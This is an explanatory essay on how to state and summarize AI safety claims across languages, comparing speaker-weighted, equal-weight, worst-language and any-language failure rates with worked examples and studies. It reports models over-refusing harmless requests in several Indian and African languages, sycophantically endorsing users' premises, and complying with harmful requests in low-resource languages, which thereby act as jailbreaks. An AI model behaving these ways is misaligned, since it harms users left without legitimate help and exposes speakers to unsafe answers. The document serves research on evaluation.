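# Worst-Case and Speaker-Weighted Claims about AI Safety across Languages

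## What a safety claim about many languages asserts

A company that releases a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might write in its documentation that "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests across languages". Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons, then test them by sending a list of harmful requests and counting the unsafe answers. The share of requests in one language that get an unsafe answer is that language's *failure rate*. Failure rates differ between languages, sometimes several-fold, so the 98% must summarize many numbers. It could mean that the refusal rate averaged over all users is 98%, or that the rate is at least 98% in every language. The average can be 98% even if the model refuses far fewer harmful requests in some languages.

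The developer's sentence is a *safety claim*, a statement that a model's risk of some harm stays below a stated level under stated conditions. In nuclear power, aviation and other industries where failures kill people, such a claim is the main claim of a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues split a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an AI system, the objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and the scope covers who can reach the model and which safeguards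 run alongside it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that an AI assistant with safeguards does not pose risk above some threshold, then breaks it into smaller claims that a developer can test.

By this scheme, the 98% sentence is incomplete because "across languages" does not specify which languages are covered or which summary of the failure rates must stay under 2%.

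Failure rates differ across languages largely because training data differs. A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text for training, however many people speak it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of CommonCrawl, a huge public collection of web pages used to train many models. By that measure Bengali is low-resource, despite its 285 million native speakers. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, write that a language's resources are not proportionate to its number of speakers and often reflect who had access to technology in the past.

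Models learn languages from web text in the first stage of training. Safety training comes later and is mostly in English. According to Deng and colleagues, a model can therefore end up able to follow a harmful request in Bengali without having learned to refuse it as firmly as in English. The language of a request can then act as a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented, even if the user doesn't intend it.

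However, a model can have a low failure rate in a language because it writes that language poorly. Deng and colleagues sort answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent), and count only the unsafe ones as failures. A model that answered every harmful request in Javanese with gibberish would therefore have a failure rate of zero. Gaikwad (2026) describes a similar problem in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. The model under test would reproduce English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, and Gaikwad left those requests out of the results.

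### Four summaries of the same results

A hypothetical test translates 100 harmful requests into each of three invented languages. Language A has 900 million speakers, B has 90 million and C has 10 million. The model gives an unsafe answer to 1 request in A, 10 in B and 20 in C. Five requests get unsafe answers in both B and C, and one of those five is also the request that gets an unsafe answer in A.

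The failure rate in language l is r_l, and that language's share of all speakers is w_l, so the shares add up to 1. There are L languages and N requests. The variable x_il is 1 if request i gets an unsafe answer in language l, and 0 otherwise.

| Summary | Formula | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-weighted average | Σ w_l r_l | 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 20% | 2% |
| Equal-weight average | (1/L) Σ r_l | (1% + 10% + 20%) / 3 | 10.3% |
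| Worst-language rate | max r_l | the rate in C | 20% |
| Any-language rate | (1/N) Σ_i max_l x_il | 20 requests that fail in C, plus 5 that fail only in B | 25% |

With these results, a developer could truthfully write "98% across languages", and a critic could truthfully write that a quarter of the harmful requests get through.

The speaker-weighted average is the chance of an unsafe answer when a randomly chosen speaker sends a harmful request in their own language. The worst-language rate is the rate for someone who sends everything in C, and the any-language rate is the rate for someone who tries each request in every language until one works. The equal-weight average is more like a grade for the developer, with every language counted equally. It doesn't describe any one person's situation, but it needs no population figures. Real results can spread out as much as the invented ones.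 For GPT-4 in 2023, Deng and colleagues found an average of about 6% over nine non-English languages and an any-language rate of 27%.

Both averages are at most the worst-language rate, which is at most the any-language rate. Languages with few speakers have little effect on the speaker-weighted average. If the model failed on every request in C, that average would rise from 2% to 2.8%, and the developer could still advertise 97% safety.

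Calculating the any-language rate also takes more data than calculating the other three. The failure rates alone (1%, 10% and 20%) show only that it lies between 20%, if every request that fails in A or B also fails in C, and 31%, if no request fails in more than one language. If failures in the three languages were independent, it would be 28.7%. This matters for what developers publish. Peppin and colleagues want them to report performance in each language, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, advises against collapsing results into a single aggregate score. Readers could calculate the two averages and the worst-language rate from a table of rates by language, but they would need the results for each request to calculate the any-language rate.

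The worst-language and any-language rates also give developers an incentive to test fewer languages, because more thorough testing can make the results look worse. Adding a language to the test can raise or lower either average, but it can only raise these two rates or leave them unchanged.

### Who meets the failure

Which summary a claim should use depends on how people encounter unsafe answers. Deng and colleagues distinguished two scenarios. In the unintentional one, a user who writes in a language other than English bypasses the safeguards without meaning to. In the intentional one, someone sets out to defeat them. Peppin and colleagues make the same distinction between users exposed to harm by missing safeguards and malicious actors who seek out those gaps.

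*Accidental harm* is harm from an unsafe answer to a user who was not trying to defeat the safeguards, such as a person in distress who asks about self-harm and gets instructions. Such users write in the language they would normally use, so their risk is the failure rate in that language. If people in every language ask such questions about equally often, the speaker-weighted average failure rate tracks the total number of people harmed.

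In *adversarial misuse*, someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm and looks for gaps in its safeguards. An attacker can choose a language regardless of how many people speak it, and with machine translation they don't need to speak it themselves.

Claims about misuse may need worst-case coverage, while claims about accidental harm may not. The closest published statement of this hypothesis is in the Frontier Model Forum brief, which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It recommends broader language coverage for adversarial testing because "adversarial attacks can exploit any language even where ordinary usage is limited". This supports the claim about misuse. The claim that an average is good enough for accidental harm is an inference from how malicious and ordinary users behave, and the Forum does not endorse it.

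Both halves are open to objection. The 10 million speakers of language C face a failure rate twenty times that of A's speakers, and a developer who quotes them an average of 2% has told them nothing useful about their own risk. Arguably, a company owes each of its users some minimum, whatever the average. On the misuse side, a high failure rate in the weakest language may overstate the danger, because if the model writes that language badly, its unsafe answers may be of little help to anyone. The danger depends on *uplift*, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and the Forum wants evaluations of these severe risks to measure uplift instead of compliance with the developer's rules.

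The two-way split tends to obscure a group in between, casual misusers, who want harmful help, ask for it plainly in their own language and give up when the model refuses. Deng and colleagues' unintentional scenario describes this group rather well. They simulated it with openly harmful requests and no added trick, and some of the people who type such requests are surely not innocent. The right summary for casual misuse is again an average. Strictly, it should weight each language by its share of casual misusers, but nobody has that number, so the share of speakers has to be used instead.

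The casual misuser differs from the "novice" of Clymer and colleagues, who has little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, but is persistent. They define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm, which is plenty of time to try a second language. "Safe against misuse by novices" could therefore call for an average across languages if the developer means casual misusers, or for a maximum if the developer means persistent ones.

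### The worst of the languages tested

Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* puts the number of languages in use at 7,164. Most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20, according to the Frontier Model Forum. "Worst language" therefore means the worst language tested, and an untested one may be worse.

The phrase "all languages" needs the same caution. In the safety benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), the column of scores with that heading covers four languages, including English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score a perfect 1.00 both in English and overall, so their average and worst-case scores are practically the same across those four languages. Any remaining difference between average and worst-case safety lies in languages the benchmark doesn't test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall. The overall score understates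 the gap because English supplies a quarter of the prompts. The remaining prompts must average about 0.49, and at least one of the other three languages must score that low or lower.

Untested languages weaken a claim about the speaker-weighted average much less than a claim about the worst language. Suppose the tested languages cover a share c of all speakers and the speaker-weighted failure rate among them is R. The rate for everyone then lies between cR, if the model never fails in the untested languages, and cR + (1 − c), if it always does. With 95% of speakers covered and a measured rate of 2%, the range runs from 1.9% to 6.9%. Covering that many speakers is difficult. Ethnologue reports that 23 languages account for more than half the world's population, but a test confined to them could leave out almost half, and the same 2% would then be compatible with an overall rate anywhere from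 about 1% to about 51%. Still, each large language that a developer adds narrows the range. The worst-language rate, by contrast, could be 100% until every language has been tested. A worst-case claim therefore needs some further argument about the untested languages, for instance that failure rates depend on something measurable, such as the amount of training text. A developer could instead restrict the claim to a list of named languages, which is honest but offers little protection against an attacker, who can use a language that is not on the list.

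Testers also can't simply work through the remaining thousands of languages. Peppin and colleagues report that usable data is easy to find for only about 1,500 languages. Most low-resource languages still cannot be systematically tested for safety, according to *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article from the Korea AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme. A harmful request tests a model's safety only if the model understands the request's language to some degree.

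Gaikwad concludes from this that whoever publishes a benchmark should state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does not represent, and compares such gaps to one in medicine. From 1977 to 1993 the US drug regulator kept women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, so doctors got sound data about a mostly male group and little about anyone else. In Gaikwad's own small test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of its 375 answers to the same requests were unsafe, which an English-only test would have missed. Software did both the translating and the grading, and the counts per language (between 5 and 8) are too close together to rank the five.

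### How English-centred the evidence is

Most published safety research appears to test only English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 in the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. Their search was broad, and 28% of the papers were false positives, which leaves somewhat more than 200. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 at the start of the period and by 83 at the end. Researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, even though Chinese is not a low-resource language.

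Of the papers that dealt only with English, 50.6% never named the language they studied. A reader would have to inspect the data to learn that such a paper's failure rate applies to one language. The 98% sentence omits its scope in the same way, but these papers were peer-reviewed.

Yong and colleagues also reviewed developers' system reports, the technical documents that companies publish at release, for 24 leading models. Twenty of the models were widely multilingual, but only five of the reports described any safety work in more than one language. The reports for the other multilingual models gave no basis for a claim about the average user worldwide, let alone about the worst language.

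The review stops at the end of 2024 and covers only one family of venues, so it misses machine-learning conferences and most of what companies and government institutes publish on their own. However, *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a separate survey of 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024, similarly found "a clear lack of non-English datasets". In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote in an industry brief that safety training still rarely happens outside English and, where it does, reaches only a handful of high-resource languages.

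## Weighting languages by speakers: the global utility metric

The speaker-weighted average and the equal-weight average are two settings of a single formula. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig devised it in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) to estimate how well tools such as machine translation and speech synthesis serve the world's population. The formula can be applied to failure rates with one substitution, although they weren't writing about safety.

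It starts from the *utility* u_l of a tool in language l, which is the tool's performance in that language divided by the best performance theoretically possible. Utility therefore runs from 0 to 1. The second ingredient is the *demand* d_l, the weight that the language gets. If n_l is the number of people who speak language l, and the sum runs over all languages, then

d_l = n_l^τ / Σ n^τ

The global metric is the average utility under those weights:

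M_τ = Σ d_l u_l

The exponent τ (tau) sets how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight. At τ = 1 the weight is proportional to the number of speakers, so every person counts equally. At τ = 0 every language counts equally, because any number to the power of zero is 1. Values in between are compromises. At τ = 0.5, for instance, a language with 100 times as many speakers as another gets 10 times the weight.

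Blasi and colleagues applied the metric to published results for six tasks, and most scored substantially better at τ = 1 than at τ = 0. They also asked which languages a developer should improve first to raise M_τ the most. A language can add at most d_l(1 − u_l), its weight times its shortfall, so the answer depends on τ. Near τ = 1, the priorities are populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, even though tools already serve them fairly well. At intermediate values, they are languages that are both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Yoruba and Bengali. Near τ = 0, they are languages of very small communities, such as Aimele, Itelmen and Warlpiri.

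For safety, the natural substitute for utility is the share of harmful requests that get no unsafe answer, u_l = 1 − r_l. Then 1 − M_1 is the speaker-weighted average failure rate and 1 − M_0 is the equal-weight average. The results below are for the three invented languages from the earlier example, which have 900, 90 and 10 million speakers and failure rates of 1%, 10% and 20%.

| τ | Weights of A, B and C | Average failure rate | Percentage points due to A, B and C | Average if C fails completely |
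|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 2.0% | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 70%, 22%, 7% | 4.4% | 0.7, 2.2, 1.5 | 10.3% |
| 0 | 33% each | 10.3% | 0.3, 3.3, 6.7 | 37.0% |

The fourth column reproduces the pattern Blasi and colleagues found. At τ = 1, a developer gains as much by eliminating the last 1% of failures in A as by eliminating all the failures in B. The largest gain comes from eliminating failures in B at τ = 0.5 and in C at τ = 0.

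### Why no value of τ gives the worst case

No τ between 0 and 1 reaches the worst-language rate of 20%, because the result is always an average.

With thousands of languages, the gap between the average and the worst-language rate can be very large. Suppose a model fails on 1% of harmful requests in every language except one, which has 10,000 speakers and in which it fails every time. The worst-language rate is 100%, but in a world of 8 billion speakers the average at τ = 1 is 1.0001%. Weighting 7,164 languages equally raises the average only to 1.014%.

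Negative values of τ don't recover the worst-language rate either. They give small languages more weight than large ones, and in the limit all the weight goes to the smallest language, which may not be the worst. τ acts on population figures, whereas a maximum has to depend on the test results. Raising each failure rate to a power p, taking the weighted average and then taking the p-th root gives a result that approaches the worst-language rate as p grows. For the invented languages with speaker weights, the result is 2% at p = 1 and 12.6% at p = 10.

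The setting τ = 1 does have a technical advantage over both equal weighting and the maximum, because its result doesn't depend on where one language ends and the next begins. Blasi and colleagues report that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. If a tester splits Swahili in two, the speaker-weighted average stays the same because each person still counts once. The equal-weight average changes, and the worst-language rate can rise.

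### Adding a measure of inequality

In *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) applied the metric to English and India's 22 official "scheduled" languages. They chose τ = 1 because of their "people-centric aim to measure benefit for all speakers". By their speaker figures, this gives Hindi 44% of the weight and Bodo, which has 1.6 million speakers, 0.1%.

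They were aware that an average can rise because the best-served languages improve further, so they added the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It is 0 if a model performs equally well in every language and approaches 1 if only one language out of many works at all. With n languages and their scores y_i sorted from lowest to highest, it is

G = (1/n) × (n + 1 − 2 Σ (n + 1 − i) y_i / Σ y_i)

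A second number of this kind is worth having. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) used their own measures to compare 13 model variants on 11 datasets, and found that better overall performance doesn't necessarily come with greater fairness across languages.

However, the Gini coefficient is an awkward measure for safety claims. For the invented languages, it is 0.05 when calculated from the safe-answer rates (99%, 90% and 80%), which looks like near-perfect equality, but 0.41 when calculated from the failure rates (1%, 10% and 20%). Both figures come from the same test results, so a developer could publish whichever looks better. Khanuja and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the coefficient ignores scale, meaning that multiplying every score by the same factor changes nothing. For a safety claim this is a serious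 limitation, because a model that gives unsafe answers to half of all harmful requests in every language gets a 0, the score for perfect equality.

*GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is a public leaderboard that reports the metric at τ = 1 and τ = 0, along with the Gini coefficient. For named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations, the best systems together scored 0.4489 at τ = 1 and 0.0067 at τ = 0. Most of that difference comes from coverage. The systems covered 60 of the 6,671 languages on the list, which are the first languages of 59% of the world's population. Average utility within the covered languages works out at about 0.75 under either weighting.

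GlobalBench gives a language without test data a utility of zero. Applied to safety, that convention would treat every untested language as one where the model always fails, the upper end of the range calculated earlier for such languages. This is harsh, but it removes the incentive to leave languages out, since testing one more could only improve the average. In GlobalBench, thousands of zeros also push the Gini coefficient above 0.99 for all six tasks with results, making it nearly useless for comparisons.

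*GlobalBench* uses τ = 0.4 to rank the most under-served languages, and its only justification is that this value strikes a better balance between people and languages. Punjabi, Portuguese and Wu Chinese rank near the top. Any other intermediate τ would also be a judgement call. The two extremes are easier to defend, because "each person counts once" and "each language counts once" are principles that a reader can accept or reject.

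Developers' effort currently follows neither principle very closely. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explained only about 30% of the variation in model counts (on logarithmic scales). Breton, with around 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with around 31 million.

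### Whom the weights should count

Even at τ = 1, the metric depends on who counts as a speaker. *GlobalBench* counts people by their first language. Khanuja and colleagues add up first-, second- and third-language speakers, so a trilingual person counts three times and their total for India, 1.57 billion, exceeds the country's population. The choice matters most for languages that people use to communicate across groups. *DONDO* (2026), a project that publishes speech-recognition models for African languages including Hausa and Wolof, estimates that the indigenous languages it covers have about 115 million native speakers but about 290 million speakers in total.

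Many speakers of a language also don't use AI. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, estimated that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, against 21.3% elsewhere. Much of the gap reflects income, electricity and internet access. After adjusting for these and for age, Misra and colleagues still attributed a shortfall of about 20% to language (confidence interval 4% to 38%). For a claim about accidental harm, weighting by speakers therefore gives too much weight to languages whose speakers are mostly offline, because people who never use a product can't get an unsafe answer from it.

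A developer knows which languages its users write in, but outsiders have had to rely on public logs. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compared the languages of a sample of 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, with estimates for all internet users. Hindi speakers make up an estimated 4.8% of internet users, but only one of the 600 conversations was in Hindi. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from five chatbot platforms, and 18% of them were in Japanese, an implausibly high share for chatbot use in general. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site for comparing models, where visitors write mostly in French. The best recent figures come from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which assigns each adult user the language of the largest share of their messages. By this measure, more than half of active users now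 write mainly in a language other than English.

| What the count covers | English | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, as a share of world population | 5.1% | Misra and colleagues |
| Internet users | 25.9% | *Whose Facts Count?* |
| Active adult ChatGPT users, by main language | under 50% | OpenAI |
| Conversations from five chatbot platforms | 61.8% | *ShareChat* |
| Conversations on Chatbot Arena | 76.3% | *Whose Facts Count?* |
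| Prompts on the French government's site | 8.6% | *compar:IA* |

The weight of English varies by a factor of 15 across the rows. English usually has one of the lowest failure rates, so a developer who weights by Chatbot Arena traffic will report a much better average than one who weights the same test results by native speakers. The right weights also differ between products. On ChatGPT, the top three languages after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whereas Mandarin and Hindi are among the top priorities under speaker weighting.

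A user's country is a poor substitute for their language. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), only 60.7% of the Australian conversations were in English, and 11.3% were in Persian, though some of those users may have been connecting from abroad.

### Bilingual users who switch to English

Many people who speak a low-resource language don't use it with a chatbot. *RealityTest* (2026) recruited participants in five languages through Prolific, a paid-study website. In the Hindi group, 86% gave Hindi as their primary language but only 13% used AI in it. The drop was smaller for Spanish (from 85% to 64%) and French (from 64% to 50%). Hindi speakers who take paid online studies are probably more comfortable in English than most, and 91% of this group used AI every day, so 13% may well be too low for Hindi speakers overall. But *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) found the same habit in a very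 different group. The 42 students it surveyed, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, typically preferred Papiamentu with their families, Dutch at university and English with AI.

The largest study of the question, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), covers 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users who mainly wrote in English tended to exceed the estimated share of the population who know English at all. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally lower. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

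Model quality seems to be part of the reason. Daepp and Slaughter compared each language's use with average scores on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many languages. Languages that scored below about 65 were generally used less than a hundredth as much as English, and above that threshold use tended to rise with the score. They stress that this is a correlation, and that models have improved since 2024.

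When speakers of languages with high failure rates switch to English, the average user's risk is lower than an estimate weighted by speaker numbers. People who can't switch still face the full failure rate of their own language, and they are likely to have less education.

### From failure rates to expected harm

For accidental harm, the relevant quantity is the number of people who get a harmful answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure per query. With several languages, the expected total is the number of risky conversations in each language times that language's failure rate, summed over all languages. Dividing this sum by the total number of risky conversations gives an average failure rate, which has the same form as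 1 − M_1 but weights languages by risky conversations instead of speakers.

The same idea has a long history in software engineering. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, defines an *operational profile* as the probability distribution of the demands that users make on a system. Zhao then calculates the chance of failure by weighting each demand that triggers a failure by how often it occurs. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A safety gap in a language that almost nobody uses with the product resembles a 5,000-year fault, unless someone deliberately looks for it. Zhao therefore treats security against adversaries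 as a separate question.

Some types of risky conversation are much more common than others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights failure rates by how common each harm category is in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Self-harm came up in 0.05% of them and sexual content in 5.9%, so the same failure rate produces over a hundred times as many unsafe answers about sex as about self-harm, though each unsafe answer about sex may do far less damage. The calculation weights only by category, but a claim across languages needs to weight by language too.

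Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a month in the three invented languages, and 0.05% of them, or 50,000, concern self-harm. If these divide in proportion to speakers, the chatbot gives 450 unsafe answers in A, 450 in B and 100 in C, for a total of 1,000. If four out of five speakers of B and C write to it in A instead, the split becomes 49,000 conversations in A, 900 in B and 100 in C. The total then falls to 600 unsafe answers, so weighting by speakers would overestimate the number by two thirds.

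But overall traffic can also mislead in the other direction, because people may use a different language for risky conversations than for the rest. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), nearly half of the multilingual respondents used AI only in English. The others tended to use English for work and their other languages for personal purposes. A person in distress may be more likely to write in the language they speak at home. If all the speakers of B and C did so, the total would be 1,000 again, even if they used English for most other conversations. The best weights would therefore come from the risky conversations alone. A developer could estimate these weights by running a classifier over its own logs, if the classifier works in the languages concerned.

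Benchmark failure rates also have to resemble those in real use. Zhao warns that tests designed to provoke failures don't measure how often failures occur in operation. Testers can still oversample rare languages to get reliable rates for them, as long as they reweight the results.

The weights can change even if the failure rates don't. If the model in the example becomes more fluent in B without becoming better at refusing harmful requests in it, speakers of B may stop switching to A. If they all return to B, the monthly total rises from 600 to 924. Something like this could already be happening on ChatGPT. Among languages with at least a million active users there, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. An exposure-weighted claim therefore needs a date, and the developer has to recalculate it whenever usage or the model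 changes.

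## Accidental harm and the case for a minimum in every language: Javanese

Javanese has about 83 million speakers but little digital text. It is the opening example in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 will produce ethnic slurs and anti-Chinese conspiracy theories in Javanese but refuses to in English. It also says that a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the 1965–66 mass killings in Indonesia gets a refusal, while an English speaker gets a thoughtful answer. If both claims are true, Javanese speakers get both less protection and less help, the "dual curse" of the title.

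Lucas and colleagues cite only *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) for both statements, and it supports neither. Its initial experiments ended in August 2023, two years before OpenAI released GPT-5. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a general list of harmful requests, which they machine-translated from English. They asked no harmless questions and report nothing about Indonesian history or anti-Chinese content. Later in their paper, Lucas and colleagues attribute much the same behaviour to GPT-4, with the same citation.

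Shen and colleagues found that 34% of GPT-4's on-topic answers in Javanese were harmful, against 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages. When the 21% of answers that were irrelevant or nonsensical are included, the failure rate in Javanese was about 27% of all the harmful requests. Lucas and colleagues also quote a rise from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages. But the 1% comes from other high-resource languages, because there is no GPT-4 result for English, and the nine low-resource rates average 30%. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures rest on this one study and call for others to replicate it.

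*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on Javanese. It tested models on the same 500 requests in formal Indonesian and in Javanese, with translations corrected by native speakers. Some requests dealt with local matters such as ethnic stereotypes, religion and separatism. None used a jailbreak technique, so they are closer to accidental harm and casual misuse than to a determined attack.

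| Model | Unsafe answers, formal Indonesian | Unsafe answers, Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| SeaLLMs-v3 | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| SEA-LION-v3 | 11.0% | 25.0% |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 26.6% |
| Sailor2 | 40.2% | 39.2% |

Most of these models were clearly less safe in Javanese, by up to a factor of 2.3. GPT-4o's gap was nine requests out of 500, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesia, did much worse in Javanese than GPT-4o. Azmi and colleagues had no English baseline, so their results can't confirm the contrast with English that Lucas and colleagues describe.

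### Refusing harmless questions

The student's unanswered question would be an example of *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request. Lucas and colleagues argue that over-refusal is itself a harm because it cuts people off from legitimate help, pushes them towards less regulated tools or another language, and can amount to quiet censorship. Their main figure for it is the drop in relevant answers that Shen and colleagues measured, from nearly 100% to about 80%. But that drop came from irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless ones.

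Other studies did test harmless requests, with mixed results. In all 20 of the comparisons between English and an Indian language in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models refused significantly more harmless prompts in the Indian language. In English, they refused only 1.5% to 2.8%. The highest rate in *IndicSafe* (2026) was 61.6%, for a Mistral model in Punjabi. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts overall, and the African languages stood out for a larger share of off-target answers. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), by contrast, most of the ten models were more willing to respond in Southeast Asian languages than in English, and their responses were less safe.

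So models do over-refuse more in some languages, but not in all low-resource languages, and none of these results shows what happens to the student's question in Javanese. Lucas and colleagues propose that developers publish two rates for each language, one for harmful requests that succeed and one for harmless requests refused. This is a good idea even if their example is wrong, because a model that refused everything in Javanese would score perfectly on the first rate and be useless.

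### Why an average might be enough

Accidental harm rises with usage, so a developer with limited time prevents the most of it by working on languages where the failure rate multiplied by the number of risky conversations is highest. In the earlier example of 50,000 conversations about self-harm a month, halving the failure rate prevents 225 unsafe answers a month in language A (900 million speakers, 1% failure rate) and 50 in language C (10 million speakers, 20% failure rate).

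A developer who minimised the average would still have reason to look at Javanese, even though many of its speakers also know Indonesian and may use it with a chatbot, which would lower the number of unsafe answers. If all 83 million speakers each sent one risky request in Javanese, a failure rate of 27% would result in about 22 million unsafe answers. A billion speakers of a language with a 1% failure rate would get 10 million. Javanese would therefore be the more urgent of the two unless it were much harder to improve.

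Javanese speakers are about 1% of the world's population, so eliminating every failure in Javanese would lower a worldwide speaker-weighted average failure rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. A reader couldn't tell from the published average whether the developer had fixed those failures.

For smaller languages, the average doesn't even give the right incentive. In Shen and colleagues' results, Kamba, a Kenyan language with a few million speakers, had a failure rate of about 18% over all requests. Yet a small improvement in a very large language would prevent more harm than fixing Kamba completely. A Kamba speaker in distress could fairly object that a bad answer is no less dangerous to them just because few other people speak Kamba.

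General progress may not reach such languages either. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems for detecting harmful messages in eleven languages. More capable systems were better at telling harmful from harmless messages in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability. An average over all eleven languages would have shown only improvement. The systems tested were moderation tools, not chatbots.

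### Harm in ordinary conversation

Failure rates on harmful requests also leave out much accidental harm, because the user may have asked an innocent question. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, presented toxic local products as safe for people when answering in Hausa.

A subtler case is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. It can hurt, for example, someone who wants confirmation that a dangerous drug habit is fine. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, across 38 languages and 33 topics. They wrote two fixed replies to each prompt, one endorsing the user's premise and one declining or disagreeing, and had the prompts and replies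 translated. They calculated which reply had the higher probability per token under each model (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the endorsement was more probable. With 150 prompts per topic and language, this gave 1.1 million comparisons across the six models.

Shah and colleagues sorted the languages into 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource ones such as Hindi and Tamil, and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions. The last column below gives the unweighted average across all 38 languages.

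| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent from training | All 38 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 34.8% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 28.1% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 24.9% |

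The models did no better on dangerous topics than on neutral ones. For Mistral, the gap between the high-resource languages and the five nearly absent ones was 28.8 points on safety-critical topics, such as illegal activities, and 29.0 points on neutral topics. In languages like Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the endorsement more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics.

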